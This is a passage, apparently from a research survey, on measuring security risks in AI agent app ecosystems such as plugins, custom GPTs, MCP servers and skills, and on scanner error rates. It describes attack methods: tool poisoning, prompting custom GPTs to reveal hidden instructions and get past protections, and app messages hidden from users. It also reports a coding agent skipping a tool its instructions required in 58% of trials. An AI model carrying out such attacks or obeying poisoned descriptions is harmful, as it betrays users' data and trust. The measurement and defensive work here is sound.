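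The per-user rate also depends on how many apps each person has. If each user has k apps and chooses them independently, the share of users with at least one bad app is

U = 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

where w is the share of installations that are bad. With w at 1% and 10 apps each, U is 9.6%. Real users do not choose independently. If careless people install several bad apps and careful people install none, the same number of bad installations affects fewer people.

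To calculate a per-user rate, researchers need to know how many real users each app has and which apps each user combines. Public data provide only limited evidence of either.

### Downloads, connections and actual use

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has some of the best available data on MCP use. Stein identified 19,388 MCP servers with 177,436 tools and tracked their monthly downloads from the npm and Python package registries between November 2024 and February 2026. Only 3,854 of the servers, about 20%, had matching download records.

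Downloads were concentrated in a small part of the population. Servers from registered companies, which Stein calls official, offered about 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Popular tools could also do more:

| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |
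| Tools for open-ended settings, such as controlling a web browser | 14.3% | 45.4% |

A study that weights every tool equally would therefore understate how powerful people's installed tools are. Over the 16 months, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

An app's download count can be higher or lower than its number of users. Package registries count every download, so a developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day can account for hundreds of downloads a year. Someone who reuses a saved copy counts once, and someone who connects to a remote server isn't counted at all. Install totals on skill marketplaces, such as the 1.7 million for the copied skills on skills.sh, can also include repeats.

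Stein's data are also skewed towards programmers. About 90% of the downloads were for software and other IT tools, compared with about 80% of uses recorded by Smithery, whose figures include remote servers. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect which tools developers try out, not which ones they use routinely.

The configuration files in MCP-Eco come closer to showing a deliberate choice, because a developer has told a host to connect to a server. But they cover only people who publish their settings, and Tounoussi and colleagues say that the entries do not measure runtime use.

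An agent may also ignore a tool that it has. *CodeCompass* (2026) describes 88 trials in which a coding agent had an MCP tool for finding related parts of a program. The agent's instructions told it to call the tool before editing any file, but in 51 trials (58%) it never called the tool. In one group of 30 trials, it did not call the tool in any of them, probably because its ordinary file search seemed good enough. The 58% comes from one tool in one experiment, so it is weak evidence about other apps.

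The companies that run hosts and models hold most direct records of tool calls. Stein cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which tool calling made up about 15% of the text that models processed by late 2025. That figure does not show which apps the agents called.

To estimate the harm from an unchecked argument, as in Markdownify, researchers need the number of calls, because this weakness can usually do harm only if someone calls the tool. For a poisoned description, they need the number of connected users, because it can do harm without a call.

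### Popularity as a sign of safety

Users who cannot inspect an app's code may choose the one with the most stars on GitHub. In Kraishan's census, stars were little help in finding servers with fewer findings. The rank correlation between stars and number of findings was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that servers with more stars always have more findings.

Kraishan also compared servers while holding other properties, such as the amount of code and the age of the repository, constant. Each additional unit of log(1 + stars) then multiplied the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. Odds are the share of servers with a finding divided by the share without one. Going from no stars to 1,000 is about 6.9 units, so it multiplies the odds by

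0.78⁶·⁹ ≈ 0.18

If a server with no stars had an 11.1% chance of a high-severity finding, an otherwise identical server with 1,000 stars would have a chance of about 2.2%. But popular servers usually have more code, and the odds of a finding almost doubled with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of files, so the two effects largely cancel out. The near-zero correlation is the better guide for someone choosing between real servers, because the extra code comes with the stars. Larger projects may also have more findings partly because they give the scanner more chances to raise a false alarm.

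Kraishan also sorted the servers into ten equal groups by number of stars. High-severity findings were least common in the most popular group, at 7.5%, and most common in the second-least popular, at 18.6%. Kraishan suggests that servers in that group have enough visibility to attract users but not enough to attract scrutiny. This explanation is doubtful, because 7,156 servers had no stars. The lowest few groups must have consisted entirely of these servers, so popularity cannot explain the differences between them.

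Popular skills do not look much safer either. *Context Matters* found that 16.2% of the skills with more than 1,000 installs on skills.sh were flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19.3% of all skills there. The share was 21.4% for skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars. If a whole repository counts as flagged when any of its skills is, the share is 45.9% for all repositories and 61.4% for those with more than 1,000 installs. Repositories with more skills are more likely to contain a flagged one, so this larger gap may reflect repository size more than danger.

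## Seeing inside the apps

Stars and install counts are only indirect evidence about an app. Examining the app itself is better, but how much outsiders can examine depends mostly on where its code runs. A skill arrives on the user's computer as a folder of files, so anyone can read all of it. Kayak's plugin ran on Kayak's server, so outsiders could read only the two short files that described it.

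| What outsiders can get | Typical apps | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manifest, tool list or API specification | ChatGPT plugins, GPT Actions, remote MCP servers | What the app offers, what data it asks for, and any instructions in its descriptions | What the server does with the data |
| A hidden configuration, drawn out through the chat | Custom GPTs | Roughly what the author told the model to do | Whether the recovered text is exact and complete |
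| Source code | Skills, many local MCP servers | How the app handles its arguments and which services it contacts | Anything the app downloads later, and whether a remote copy runs the same code |
| Replies from a running server | Remote MCP servers, the servers behind Actions | How the server answered one request at one time | Its answers to other requests, and what it stores |

Source code does not replace the others, as the Apache Pinot flaw showed, so many studies combine two kinds of access.

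### Reading 268 plugin manifests

Iqbal and colleagues studied plugins in June and July 2023, mostly by reading. They started from a list of possible attacks. Some came from earlier research on websites, phones and smart-home devices. They derived the rest by asking what plugins, users and the company running the model could each do to the others, without assuming that any of them was trustworthy. They then compared the list with real plugins:

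1. They downloaded the manifests from OpenAI's store and the API specifications from the developers' servers.
2. They read each plugin's files by hand and noted what it did, what data it collected and whether it needed an account.
3. They checked whether any attack on their list would be possible through that plugin.
4. If one looked possible, they installed the plugin in ChatGPT and tried the relevant function.
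5. They revised the list when they discovered a new attack or found that an expected one could not work.

The resulting taxonomy groups attacks by who attacks whom and what the attacker wants. For 12 of its 16 attacker goals, the researchers found at least one plugin with the required capability. The table shows the six of these with the most plugins, and the other six had one or two each.

| Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
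|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 |

ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote computers, asked users for their passwords or private login keys. The store also listed two plugins named Upskillr with the same files but different developers. The researchers could not tell whether the apparent copy was malicious, because its server did not respond.

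The 27 plugins in the third row are not necessarily malicious. Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks and did not claim that any developer meant harm. They wrote that the risks could come from bugs, careless practice, unclear interfaces or the limits of the platform. ChatSSHPlug, for example, manages remote computers and needs some way to log in to them, so its request was dangerous even if its developer was honest.

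This kind of access gives firmer evidence that plugins broke store rules. OpenAI did not let developers charge for plugins, but one called PlaylistAI sent users to a payment page. Another put instructions for ChatGPT in its replies, which OpenAI also prohibited. The researchers considered testing the review process by submitting a malicious plugin, but decided against it because the plugin might have harmed users even with precautions.

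### Building a plugin to see how the others worked

Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, collected 1,038 plugins between November 2023, when the store stopped accepting new ones, and April 2024. To learn how ChatGPT communicated with plugins, they built their own with a simple API and a Google login. They used it from a test account, logged the requests that reached their server and captured the network traffic.

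ChatGPT loaded each plugin's manifest from a fixed path on the plugin's web domain. The store linked to each plugin's legal document, which was often on the same domain. The researchers replaced the end of each link with the fixed path and obtained the manifests of 368 plugins, about 35% of the total. The manifests linked to the API specifications, so the researchers could write requests and send them to the developers' servers without going through ChatGPT.

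The researchers sent requests to plugins' servers. If a server returned valid information, they counted the plugin as having broken access control, meaning a failure to limit who can use a service. They sent the requests from three internet addresses at different times because some servers answered only on some attempts.

| Result of the direct request | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Returned data, with no login required | 141 |
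| Returned data, although the manifest required a login | 24 |
| Returned data when the request included a token from the manifest | 8 |
| Refused for lack of authorization | 55 |
| Returned another error, such as "not found" | 62 |
| Blocked the request because of a rate limit | 42 |

The first three rows add up to 173 plugins, which is 17% of the 1,038 in the store and 52% of the 332 in the table. The 52% figure is the better estimate for plugins whose APIs the researchers could find, but those plugins may differ from the rest. The last two rows are also inconclusive, because a server that returned an error or limited requests could still have had a flaw.

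The count of 173 probably overstates the number of serious flaws, because OpenAI let developers choose whether to require a login and the test did not check whether the data was private. The 24 plugins that ignored their own login requirement and the 8 with a working token in the manifest, together about 10% of the 332, are much clearer failures. Open APIs can still cost their developers money, since outsiders can use them for free or overload them. Two companies accounted for 28 of the 173 cases, so the cases were not independent.

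The study confirmed a working token in only 8 of the 368 plugin manifests its researchers could open, though its introduction describes all 368 plugins as liable to leak developer credentials such as API keys and login tokens. Whether the open manifests count as leaks is also debatable. Yan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's rules kept some of the fields from users, but OpenAI also required developers to put the file at that path, and Iqbal and colleagues had been able to download manifests from the store itself.

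The manifests, unlike the store's listings, also made it possible to check the information for users against what the developer had given OpenAI. The two differed in 69 plugins: 34 had different names, 27 had different legal links and 8 had different descriptions. The comparison cannot show whether a developer changed the text on purpose, for example by adding letters to the start of a name to rank higher in an alphabetical list, or forgot to update one copy.

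After reporting their findings to OpenAI, the researchers repeated the requests on 9 April 2024, the day the plugin system closed, and 111 of the 173 plugins still returned data. Some developers of the other 62 had probably fixed the problem, but others may have switched off servers they no longer needed.

### Recovering the instructions of custom GPTs

The most important part of a custom GPT is often its instructions, which the store does not display. Because the instructions are part of the model's input, a user can sometimes get the model to repeat them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, tried this on the 10,000 most used GPTs in February 2024, of which 7,706 were still available. They used an automated browser to prompt each GPT for its configuration, and tried again for the instructions if the first attempt failed.

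| Part of the configuration | GPTs that had it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7,706 | 6,920 (90%) |
| Names of uploaded files | 2,638 | 2,322 (88%) |
| Contents of uploaded files | 2,638 | 335 (13%) |
| Details of outside APIs | 202 | 81 (40%) |

Researchers can search the recovered instructions for harmful orders that a GPT's public description leaves out. But the recovered text is the model's answer to a question, and models sometimes make things up. For example, Iqbal and colleagues saw ChatGPT present shoes as products from a shop that sells beauty goods. A researcher who recovers suspicious instructions should therefore ask again in a new conversation and compare the answers.

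The method also became less reliable over time. Zhang and colleagues repeated it every week on the 500 most popular GPTs, and from March 2024 the success rate was more than 10% lower. They think developers of popular GPTs had started to protect their instructions. If so, a later study using the same method would recover fewer instructions, and the developers with the most to hide might be the most likely to block it.

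### Data that GPT Actions ask for

To see what an Action's server receives, researchers can read the argument descriptions in the Action's API specification, since a GPT's instructions do not show this. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined the 4,592 Actions in about 119,000 GPTs collected in May 2024.

Developers described the same kind of data in many ways. One specification asked for "city, state (Required)" and another used a French phrase for the name of a municipality. Three people first sorted 1,000 descriptions into types of data. A language model then classified the rest, and the researchers added new types for descriptions that did not fit, ending with 145 types in 24 categories. Reviewers checked 2,013 of the model's classifications and found that about 92% had the right type.

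About half of the Actions asked for five or more kinds of data, and a fifth asked for at least ten. Among GPTs that had Actions, 9.1% included one that collected security credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. Most of these collected API keys, which an Action might need in order to use another service for the user. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions included one that asked for a password.

The GPT Healthy Chef shows why it helps to look at each argument. It had one Action for finding recipes and another for advertising. The recipe Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while the advertising Action received the user's whole question, including details about their health. The interface did not show users which Actions the GPT contained.

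The 5.8% figure for clear disclosure, given earlier, comes from a program that compared each Action's specification with its privacy policy. The researchers checked its results by hand for 113 Actions. About 87% of the inconsistencies the program flagged were real, and it found about 99% of those that existed, so it probably made the policies look somewhat worse than they were.

All these figures describe the data that Actions declare. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an Action may collect other data when it runs. Two Actions could load further Actions during a conversation, and a specification cannot list in advance what those would collect. Declarations can also overstate what is collected, since ChatGPT may rarely fill in an optional argument. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examines both GPTs' instructions and their Actions, which gives a fuller picture, but neither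 the instructions nor the Actions show what happens to the data on the server.

### What outsiders can see of today's ChatGPT apps

The apps that replaced custom GPTs expose a little more code. Besides the developer's MCP server, many have a widget, a small interface inside the chat. The widget's code runs in the user's browser, so anyone who connects the app can read it.

For *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) downloaded the listings of all 888 apps in OpenAI's directory on 4 May 2026, along with whatever widget code was available. They found 1,301 widgets and could analyse the code of 969. They found that 75 apps used a function that sends the model a message on the app's behalf. They also found two undocumented options for this function, one that gives the message higher priority and one that hides it from the user, but none of the third-party code they analysed used either.

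That is useful evidence, but it covers only the widget code. Some apps assemble the message at runtime, often from text that their server supplies. A developer could submit an app with a harmless message, then change the text on the server after review without changing the widget code. OpenAI's daily scans would not necessarily catch a change in what a tool returns, and they cannot show what the developer stores.

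### The part of a remote service that stays hidden

PDF Exporter, a plugin that Iqbal and colleagues tested, turned a ChatGPT conversation into a PDF. Its privacy policy said that it did not collect, store or share personal information. During the test, ChatGPT sent the plugin a conversation that contained login credentials. The PDF would look the same whether the developer deleted the conversation immediately, as the policy implies, or kept a copy.

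Publishing an app's source code would not show whether its remote server runs that code. The public code for the hobbyist's weather app might pass the city to a forecast service and save nothing, while the live server runs a modified version that returns the same forecasts but also records every request. Researchers can compare the tools that the live server lists with those in the code. A mismatch shows that the versions differ, but the code may differ even if the lists match.

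Local apps are easier to check. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertising in MCP servers by reading the code of 122,656 published packages. The researchers confirmed that each download matched its fingerprint in the package registry, so they read the same files a user would install. But a local package may do little more than connect to a remote service. Of the 52 packages that served ads, 22 passed on paid links from the operator's own server, and the researchers had to rely mostly on the operators' statements to decide who had added those links.

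They also contacted 332,130 remote addresses in November 2026. Of these, 101,363 (31%) listed their tools to anyone who asked, while 159,724 (48%) required credentials even to see the tool descriptions. As with Kraishan's scan, which also missed servers, the servers that outsiders can see do not reliably represent the rest.

Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms could host plugin code themselves, as phone app stores do, and review every update. This would work well for a unit converter but less well for Kayak, because flight searches depend on Kayak's own data and systems.

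### Permission to look

Researchers do not necessarily have permission to download everything they can. A marketplace may restrict automated copying of its listings, and the developer of each remote server may object to test requests. Researchers have set different limits on what they collect and test.

OpenAI offered no interface for downloading the GPT Store, and Yan and colleagues report that the store used technology to block automated copying of its pages. They searched GPTs Hunter, an independent directory, instead. Wu and colleagues decided not to reverse-engineer the store. They collected links from 12 outside lists and copied another 151 GPTs from the official store by hand. They still downloaded the manifests from OpenAI's site, using the identifiers in the links.

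Pouryousef and colleagues left out 13 MCP directories that blocked automated access, including the two largest, PulseMCP with 21,587 servers and mcpservers.org with 19,479. Guo and colleagues got a more complete list by working around limits the operators had deliberately set.

Testing a server also raises the question of the owner's consent. Yan and colleagues sent requests to developers' servers, some with tokens they had found in the manifests. They had to use the tokens to show that 8 of them worked. Pouryousef and colleagues used no accounts or credentials. They limited the rate of their requests, identified their program by name in the census, and did not click ad links, because a click could have cost an advertiser money. They called only tools that the server labeled read-only or whose names suggested it. Neither labels nor names guarantee that a tool is read-only, and the owners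 had not agreed to the tests in advance.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing their own apps. Wang and colleagues demonstrated their attacks only with apps they had written, in their own ChatGPT accounts, and never published the malicious ones. Such tests can show that the platform allows an attack, but not how many real apps carry it out.

The ethics of extracting GPT instructions are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues say that their study raised no ethical issues, and they only sent chat messages, as any user can. But some GPT creators had tried to keep their instructions private, and the researchers designed their last round of attempts to get around such protections. Publishing the recovered text could also help people copy the GPTs.

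Some companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they follow certain rules. This promise often depends on what the company's bug-reporting programme covers. OpenAI told Yan and colleagues that the plugin flaws were outside its programme's scope. In 2026 it gave Wang and colleagues a similar answer, because the programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. A safe harbour limited to that scope might therefore not cover research on agent apps. A promise from OpenAI would also not bind the developers who run the servers, so a study of thousands of remote apps could need permission from thousands of owners.

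## Scanning apps and measuring the scanner's errors

Finding the dangerous apps among 10,000 by reading every app's files would take one person more than two years of full-time work, at half an hour per app. Large studies therefore start with a scanner, a program that examines an app's files without running them and flags suspected problems. Scanners miss some bad apps and flag some harmless ones, so the number of flagged apps can be far from the number of bad apps.

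### Matching patterns

A pattern-based scanner searches files for text that often accompanies a problem. For the census of the official MCP registry, Kraishan wrote 31 patterns in eight classes, such as command injection and token passthrough. Different patterns apply to tool descriptions, server code, and the files that list the libraries a server needs.

The token passthrough patterns match code that copies a credential from a caller's request straight into an outgoing one. The class with the most flags, unauthenticated network exposure, covers servers that may accept calls from other machines without a login. Most of its flags come from lines that make the server listen on all of the machine's network connections, turn authentication off, or let any website call the server.

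A simple word search would also match a lot of harmless text, such as a tool description that guards against prompt injection by warning the model never to treat a web page as an instruction. Kraishan's patterns skip such warnings, along with code comments and sample passwords from vendors' documentation.

Pattern matching cannot determine how a program uses the matched text. Markdownify's fetch was a flaw because the server did not check the address first, and a pattern that finds a fetch can easily miss a check in another file. Other scanners follow a value through the code, as MCPAuthChecker did for login checks. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that also confirms its findings by running the server. That scanner flagged none of 130 servers without known flaws and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones, because it does not yet look for some kinds of flaw, such as SQL injection.

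### Having a model read the app

Pattern matching works poorly on skills, because most skills contain only ordinary language. A model-based scanner uses a language model to judge the text instead. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines the two methods. It runs a fast pattern search, can then use a language model to assess the meaning of the text, and gives each skill a risk score from 0 to 100.

ClawHub uses SkillSpector alongside a pattern-based scanner and VirusTotal, which checks files against about 70 antivirus engines. A language model with access to the scanners' results gives each skill its final rating. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues released.

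Smaller models can do part of this work more cheaply. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes one that reads a skill's instructions along with the fixed statement "This AI agent skill is malicious" and estimates whether the instructions imply the statement. It runs on the user's own computer, so there is no fee for each skill.

Unlike pattern matching, a model can take a skill's purpose into account. This matters because legitimate and malicious skills often do the same things, such as reading a password and sending it somewhere. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a study of why scanners fail, recommends checking whether a flagged action supports the skill's stated purpose, such as logging in to a service, and separating attacks from insecure code and poor documentation.

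The study sorts missed attacks into two groups. In the first, the scanner never identified the harmful part. For example, a skill called evilweather added a login key to the user's machine, which the rules did not cover. In the second, the scanner reported the harmful part but did not block the skill. The error rate therefore depends on the cutoff for blocking as well as on what the scanner detects.

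### Three error rates from one test

In November, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested several scanners on 140 skills, 80 of them malicious and 60 harmless. One was Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner, which mainly uses patterns and code analysis in its default configuration. It gave these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 73 | 7 | 80 |
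| Harmless skills | 33 | 27 | 60 |

Three rates summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 73 / (73 + 33) = 69%.
- Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags: 73 / 80 = 91%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags: 33 / 60 = 55%.

The false-positive rate divides the 33 false alarms by the number of harmless skills, so it does not depend on how many malicious skills are in the test. Precision also counts the false alarms, but it compares them with all the flagged skills, so it changes with the share of skills that are malicious. That share was more than half in this test, far higher than in a real marketplace.

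### When malicious skills are rare

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1%) are malicious, and the scanner makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would flag about 91 of the malicious skills and 5,445 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 91 of its 5,536 flags, or 1.6%, would be correct.

The general formula is

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of skills that are malicious. With r = 0.91, f = 0.55 and p = 0.01, precision is 0.016. This is called the base-rate problem: when bad apps are rare, the false alarms from the many harmless ones swamp the correct flags. The scanner finds nine tenths of the malware, yet anyone who read its flags as a count of malicious skills would report 55% instead of 1%.

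The same calculation for the other programs in the test gives low figures too:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of skills were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default | 73 | 33 | 69% | 1.6% |
| Cisco with a small language model | 68 | 40 | 63% | 1.3% |
| YARA, a general malware pattern matcher | 73 | 49 | 60% | 1.1% |
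| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 60% | 1.1% |
| The researchers' own system | 68 | 5 | 93% | 9.3% |

The researchers' system also runs each skill in an isolated environment. The system's false-positive rate of 8% is by far the lowest in the table, but nine out of ten of its flags would still be wrong in this marketplace. For half of the Cisco scanner's flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 55% to about 0.9%.

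Scanning real marketplaces may be even harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious. At that rate, about one in 380 flags from the default Cisco scanner would be correct.

The test included only 60 harmless skills, so the Cisco scanner's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 67%. Two thirds of the harmless skills in the researchers' collection came from a public list and had not been independently checked, so some of the 33 false alarms may have been real detections. Neither problem changes the main result much. Even with a false-positive rate of 42%, only about 2% of the flags would be right.

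Adding a language model does not guarantee fewer false alarms. In the same test, the default Cisco scanner flagged 33 harmless skills, and the version with a model flagged 40. That model had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have done better. The researchers' own system used a much larger model for its final decisions, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from its design.

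The system still made some odd mistakes. It rated a harmless skill called research-lookup malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100. The skill's instructions included a command that downloads and immediately runs an installer, which malware often does, but the installer came from the vendor's own site. The skill also sent an API key to the service the key was for. In its report, the system labeled the installation command benign but still gave the verdict "malware".

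### One scanner, two very different results

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, tested the Cisco scanner on a much larger collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. Their results look as if they came from a different program:

| Test | What counted as a flag | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | 91% | 55% |
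| Wang and colleagues | An alert of medium severity or higher | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | An alert of high or critical severity | 6.4% | 0.8% |

The cutoff explains part of the difference. Truong-Le and colleagues chose their cutoff on a separate set of 560 skills, most of them malicious, where a low cutoff does little harm. The two tests also used different skills, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's SKILL.md file, so it could not detect attacks in separate scripts. The two papers don't give enough information to determine how much each choice mattered.

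Neither setting is good enough to use on its own. With the high-severity cutoff and 1% of skills malicious, about 8% of flags would be correct, which is better than 1.6%, but the scanner would miss 94 of every 100 malicious skills. SkillSpector's pattern stage performed similarly on this collection, with a recall of 3.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. *SkillScreen* reports a recall of 10.5% for a static scanner on the same benchmark, and cites NVIDIA for it. Wang and colleagues got 15.1% by counting SkillSpector's milder warnings, so different settings could explain the difference between 3.3% and 10.5%.

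Wang and colleagues also trained simple programs to recognise malicious skills by their words. The best one flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the test skills came from the same sources as the training skills, but 62.4% when they came from three new sources. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the new sources, mainly because it flagged most unfamiliar writing. A detector's published score can therefore depend heavily on whether the test skills resemble its training skills.

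None of these tests included deliberate attempts to evade the scanners. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that most scanners missed disguised skills in another 2026 test.

### Correcting the registry census

Kraishan's raw results for MCP servers would have the same problem as a raw count of flagged skills, so Kraishan measured the scanner's precision and adjusted for it. Precision depends on the mix of good and bad apps, so Kraishan measured it on a sample from the census rather than using a figure from someone else's test.

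The sample contained 294 flags, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any, with no more than one flag per server. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had flagged nothing. One person judged all 414 cases by written rules and counted a flag as wrong if the code did not settle whether it was right, which makes the precision figures conservative. Because there was only one rater, it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

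The correction is

corrected prevalence = flagged share × precision

For unauthenticated network exposure, the scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers, or 9.57%. Of the 42 flags in the sample, 30 were right, so precision was 0.71:

9.57% × 0.71 = 6.8%

For command injection, it flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%, but only 7 of the 42 flags were right, so precision was 0.17:

1.06% × 0.17 = 0.18%

The corrected estimate is about 25 servers with command injection instead of 152. The full results are:

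| Class | Servers flagged | Flagged share | Precision | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Library with no fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching unchecked addresses | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Excess authority | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
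| Token passthrough | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | Not measured | Not estimated |

Precision was high for problems visible in a single line of code, such as a library listed without a version number, and low for problems that depend on what the program does next. For example, to confirm a command injection, a reviewer has to check whether the suspicious text ever reaches the code that runs commands. Kraishan suggests that developers can let the precise patterns block a release automatically, but should check matches from the other patterns with a program that follows data through the code before showing them to anyone.

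The correction also moves command injection from the fourth most common of the seven problems to the least common. It was the most common flaw in Shi and colleagues' collection, but that collection included only reported flaws, while the census covers every server with code to scan.

Each precision figure is rough because it is based on 42 checks per class. For command injection, the precision range is 0.08 to 0.31, which puts the corrected prevalence between 0.09% and 0.32%. Kraishan also measured precision per flag but applied it to servers. A server with several flags is more likely to have at least one real problem, so some of the corrected figures could be slightly too low.

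### What the correction leaves out

The larger gap is that the correction removes false alarms but does not add the problems that the scanner missed. To account for both errors, a researcher also has to divide by recall:

true prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

Kraishan could not measure recall for the whole registry, because that would require knowing every real problem in it. Recall among the labeled cases was at least 0.94 in each class, but this is weak evidence of recall across the registry, because flagged files made up a far larger share of the sample than of the registry.

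Two of the 120 unflagged files had a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%, which Kraishan describes as small. But the scanner flagged nothing in at least 244,000 files. If the 120 were typical, it would have missed problems in roughly 4,000 of those files.

Both of the problems the scanner missed were token passthrough, for which it flagged only 98 servers. The true figure for that class could therefore be several times higher than the corrected 0.54%. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the plausible miss rate runs from 0.5% to 5.9%, but even 0.5% would mean more than 1,000 missed files. Kraishan describes the corrected figures as lower bounds.

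### No overt tool poisoning

The scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. From this, Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of the servers, or about four, have poisoning of the obvious kind that published demonstrations use. By contrast, an early study reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of the MCP servers it examined.

The limit of 0.027% is too low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Using 4,238 instead of 14,353 in the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.09%. Both limits also assume that the scanner would have recognised every poisoned description it read. Nobody tested this, since there were no flags to check and Kraishan did not report planting any poisoned descriptions for the scanner to find.

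The result therefore cannot exclude several kinds of poisoning:

- text in invisible characters or some other disguise that the four patterns for this class do not match
- descriptions that sound ordinary, such as the offer to check dates that let the hobbyist's weather app read private messages
- descriptions in servers with no public code, which include many remote services
- descriptions that a server assembles while running or changes later

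It is still useful evidence, because if attackers routinely published servers whose descriptions told the model to ignore its user and read password files, the scanner would probably have found at least one. Criminals have put plain instructions like these in malicious skills. Skills may differ from servers in this way because they are easier to publish and agents follow them more directly.

Category names can also mislead. A SkillSpector warning in the category "MCP Tool Poisoning" does not mean that anyone found an attack. SkillSpector assigned that category to 5,084 skills on ClawHub, and the marketplace rated 1,621 of those clean.

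### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Researchers sometimes run several scanners and see whether they agree. Koc and colleagues did this with the three scanners that ClawHub uses. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but 29,153 of those (81.9%) were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468, or 0.69% of all the skills.

The scanners disagree partly because they flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the pattern-based scanner 6.6%. A scanner that flags nearly half the marketplace will have many flags that no other scanner shares, and SkillSpector alone accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153.

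Koc and colleagues report that both scanners in any pair flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. SkillSpector and the pattern-based scanner had the highest overlap, which could not have exceeded 13.5% because SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills. Still, SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern-based scanner flagged.

The low overlap between VirusTotal and the pattern-based scanner is better evidence of real disagreement, because the two flagged similar numbers of skills. They had only 586 flagged skills in common, about 13% of the pattern-based scanner's total. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 8%.

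### Different targets or too many flags

Koc and colleagues explain the disagreement by what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal looks for known malware in files. The pattern-based scanner looks for risky code and exposed passwords. SkillSpector mainly judges whether the skill's instructions and permissions could lead an agent to do something dangerous. The final ClawHub ratings fit this explanation:

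| ClawHub's final rating | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Pattern-based scanner flagged | SkillSpector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and SkillSpector flagged most of those rated suspicious. A marketplace that used only SkillSpector would have missed 192 of the 206 malicious skills.

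This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that chose the ratings could see the scanners' results. If the model tended to follow VirusTotal's malware results, its ratings would match them even when VirusTotal was wrong. Koc and colleagues also note that SkillSpector and the final rating both rely on language models, so they may agree because they work in similar ways. They ask others not to treat the ratings as ground truth.

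The same table supports the view that scanners flag too much. SkillSpector flagged a third of the skills that ClawHub rated clean. One of these, a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, got the maximum risk score of 100. The skill does access private notes, as its description states, but the user installed it to do that. Koc and colleagues regard the flag and the clean rating as both correct, because the user learns from the flag what access they are accepting. The flag is still a false alarm for anyone counting malicious skills.

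In *Context Matters*, five scanners all checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%). Exactly one scanner flagged 6,032, and all five flagged only 33. Across the whole marketplace, flag rates ranged from 3.8% for the security company Socket's scanner to 27.3% for the researchers' own GPT-5.3 analysis. Socket's low rate doesn't fully explain why all five agreed on so few skills, because at that rate they could still have agreed on up to about 1,000 of the 27,111.

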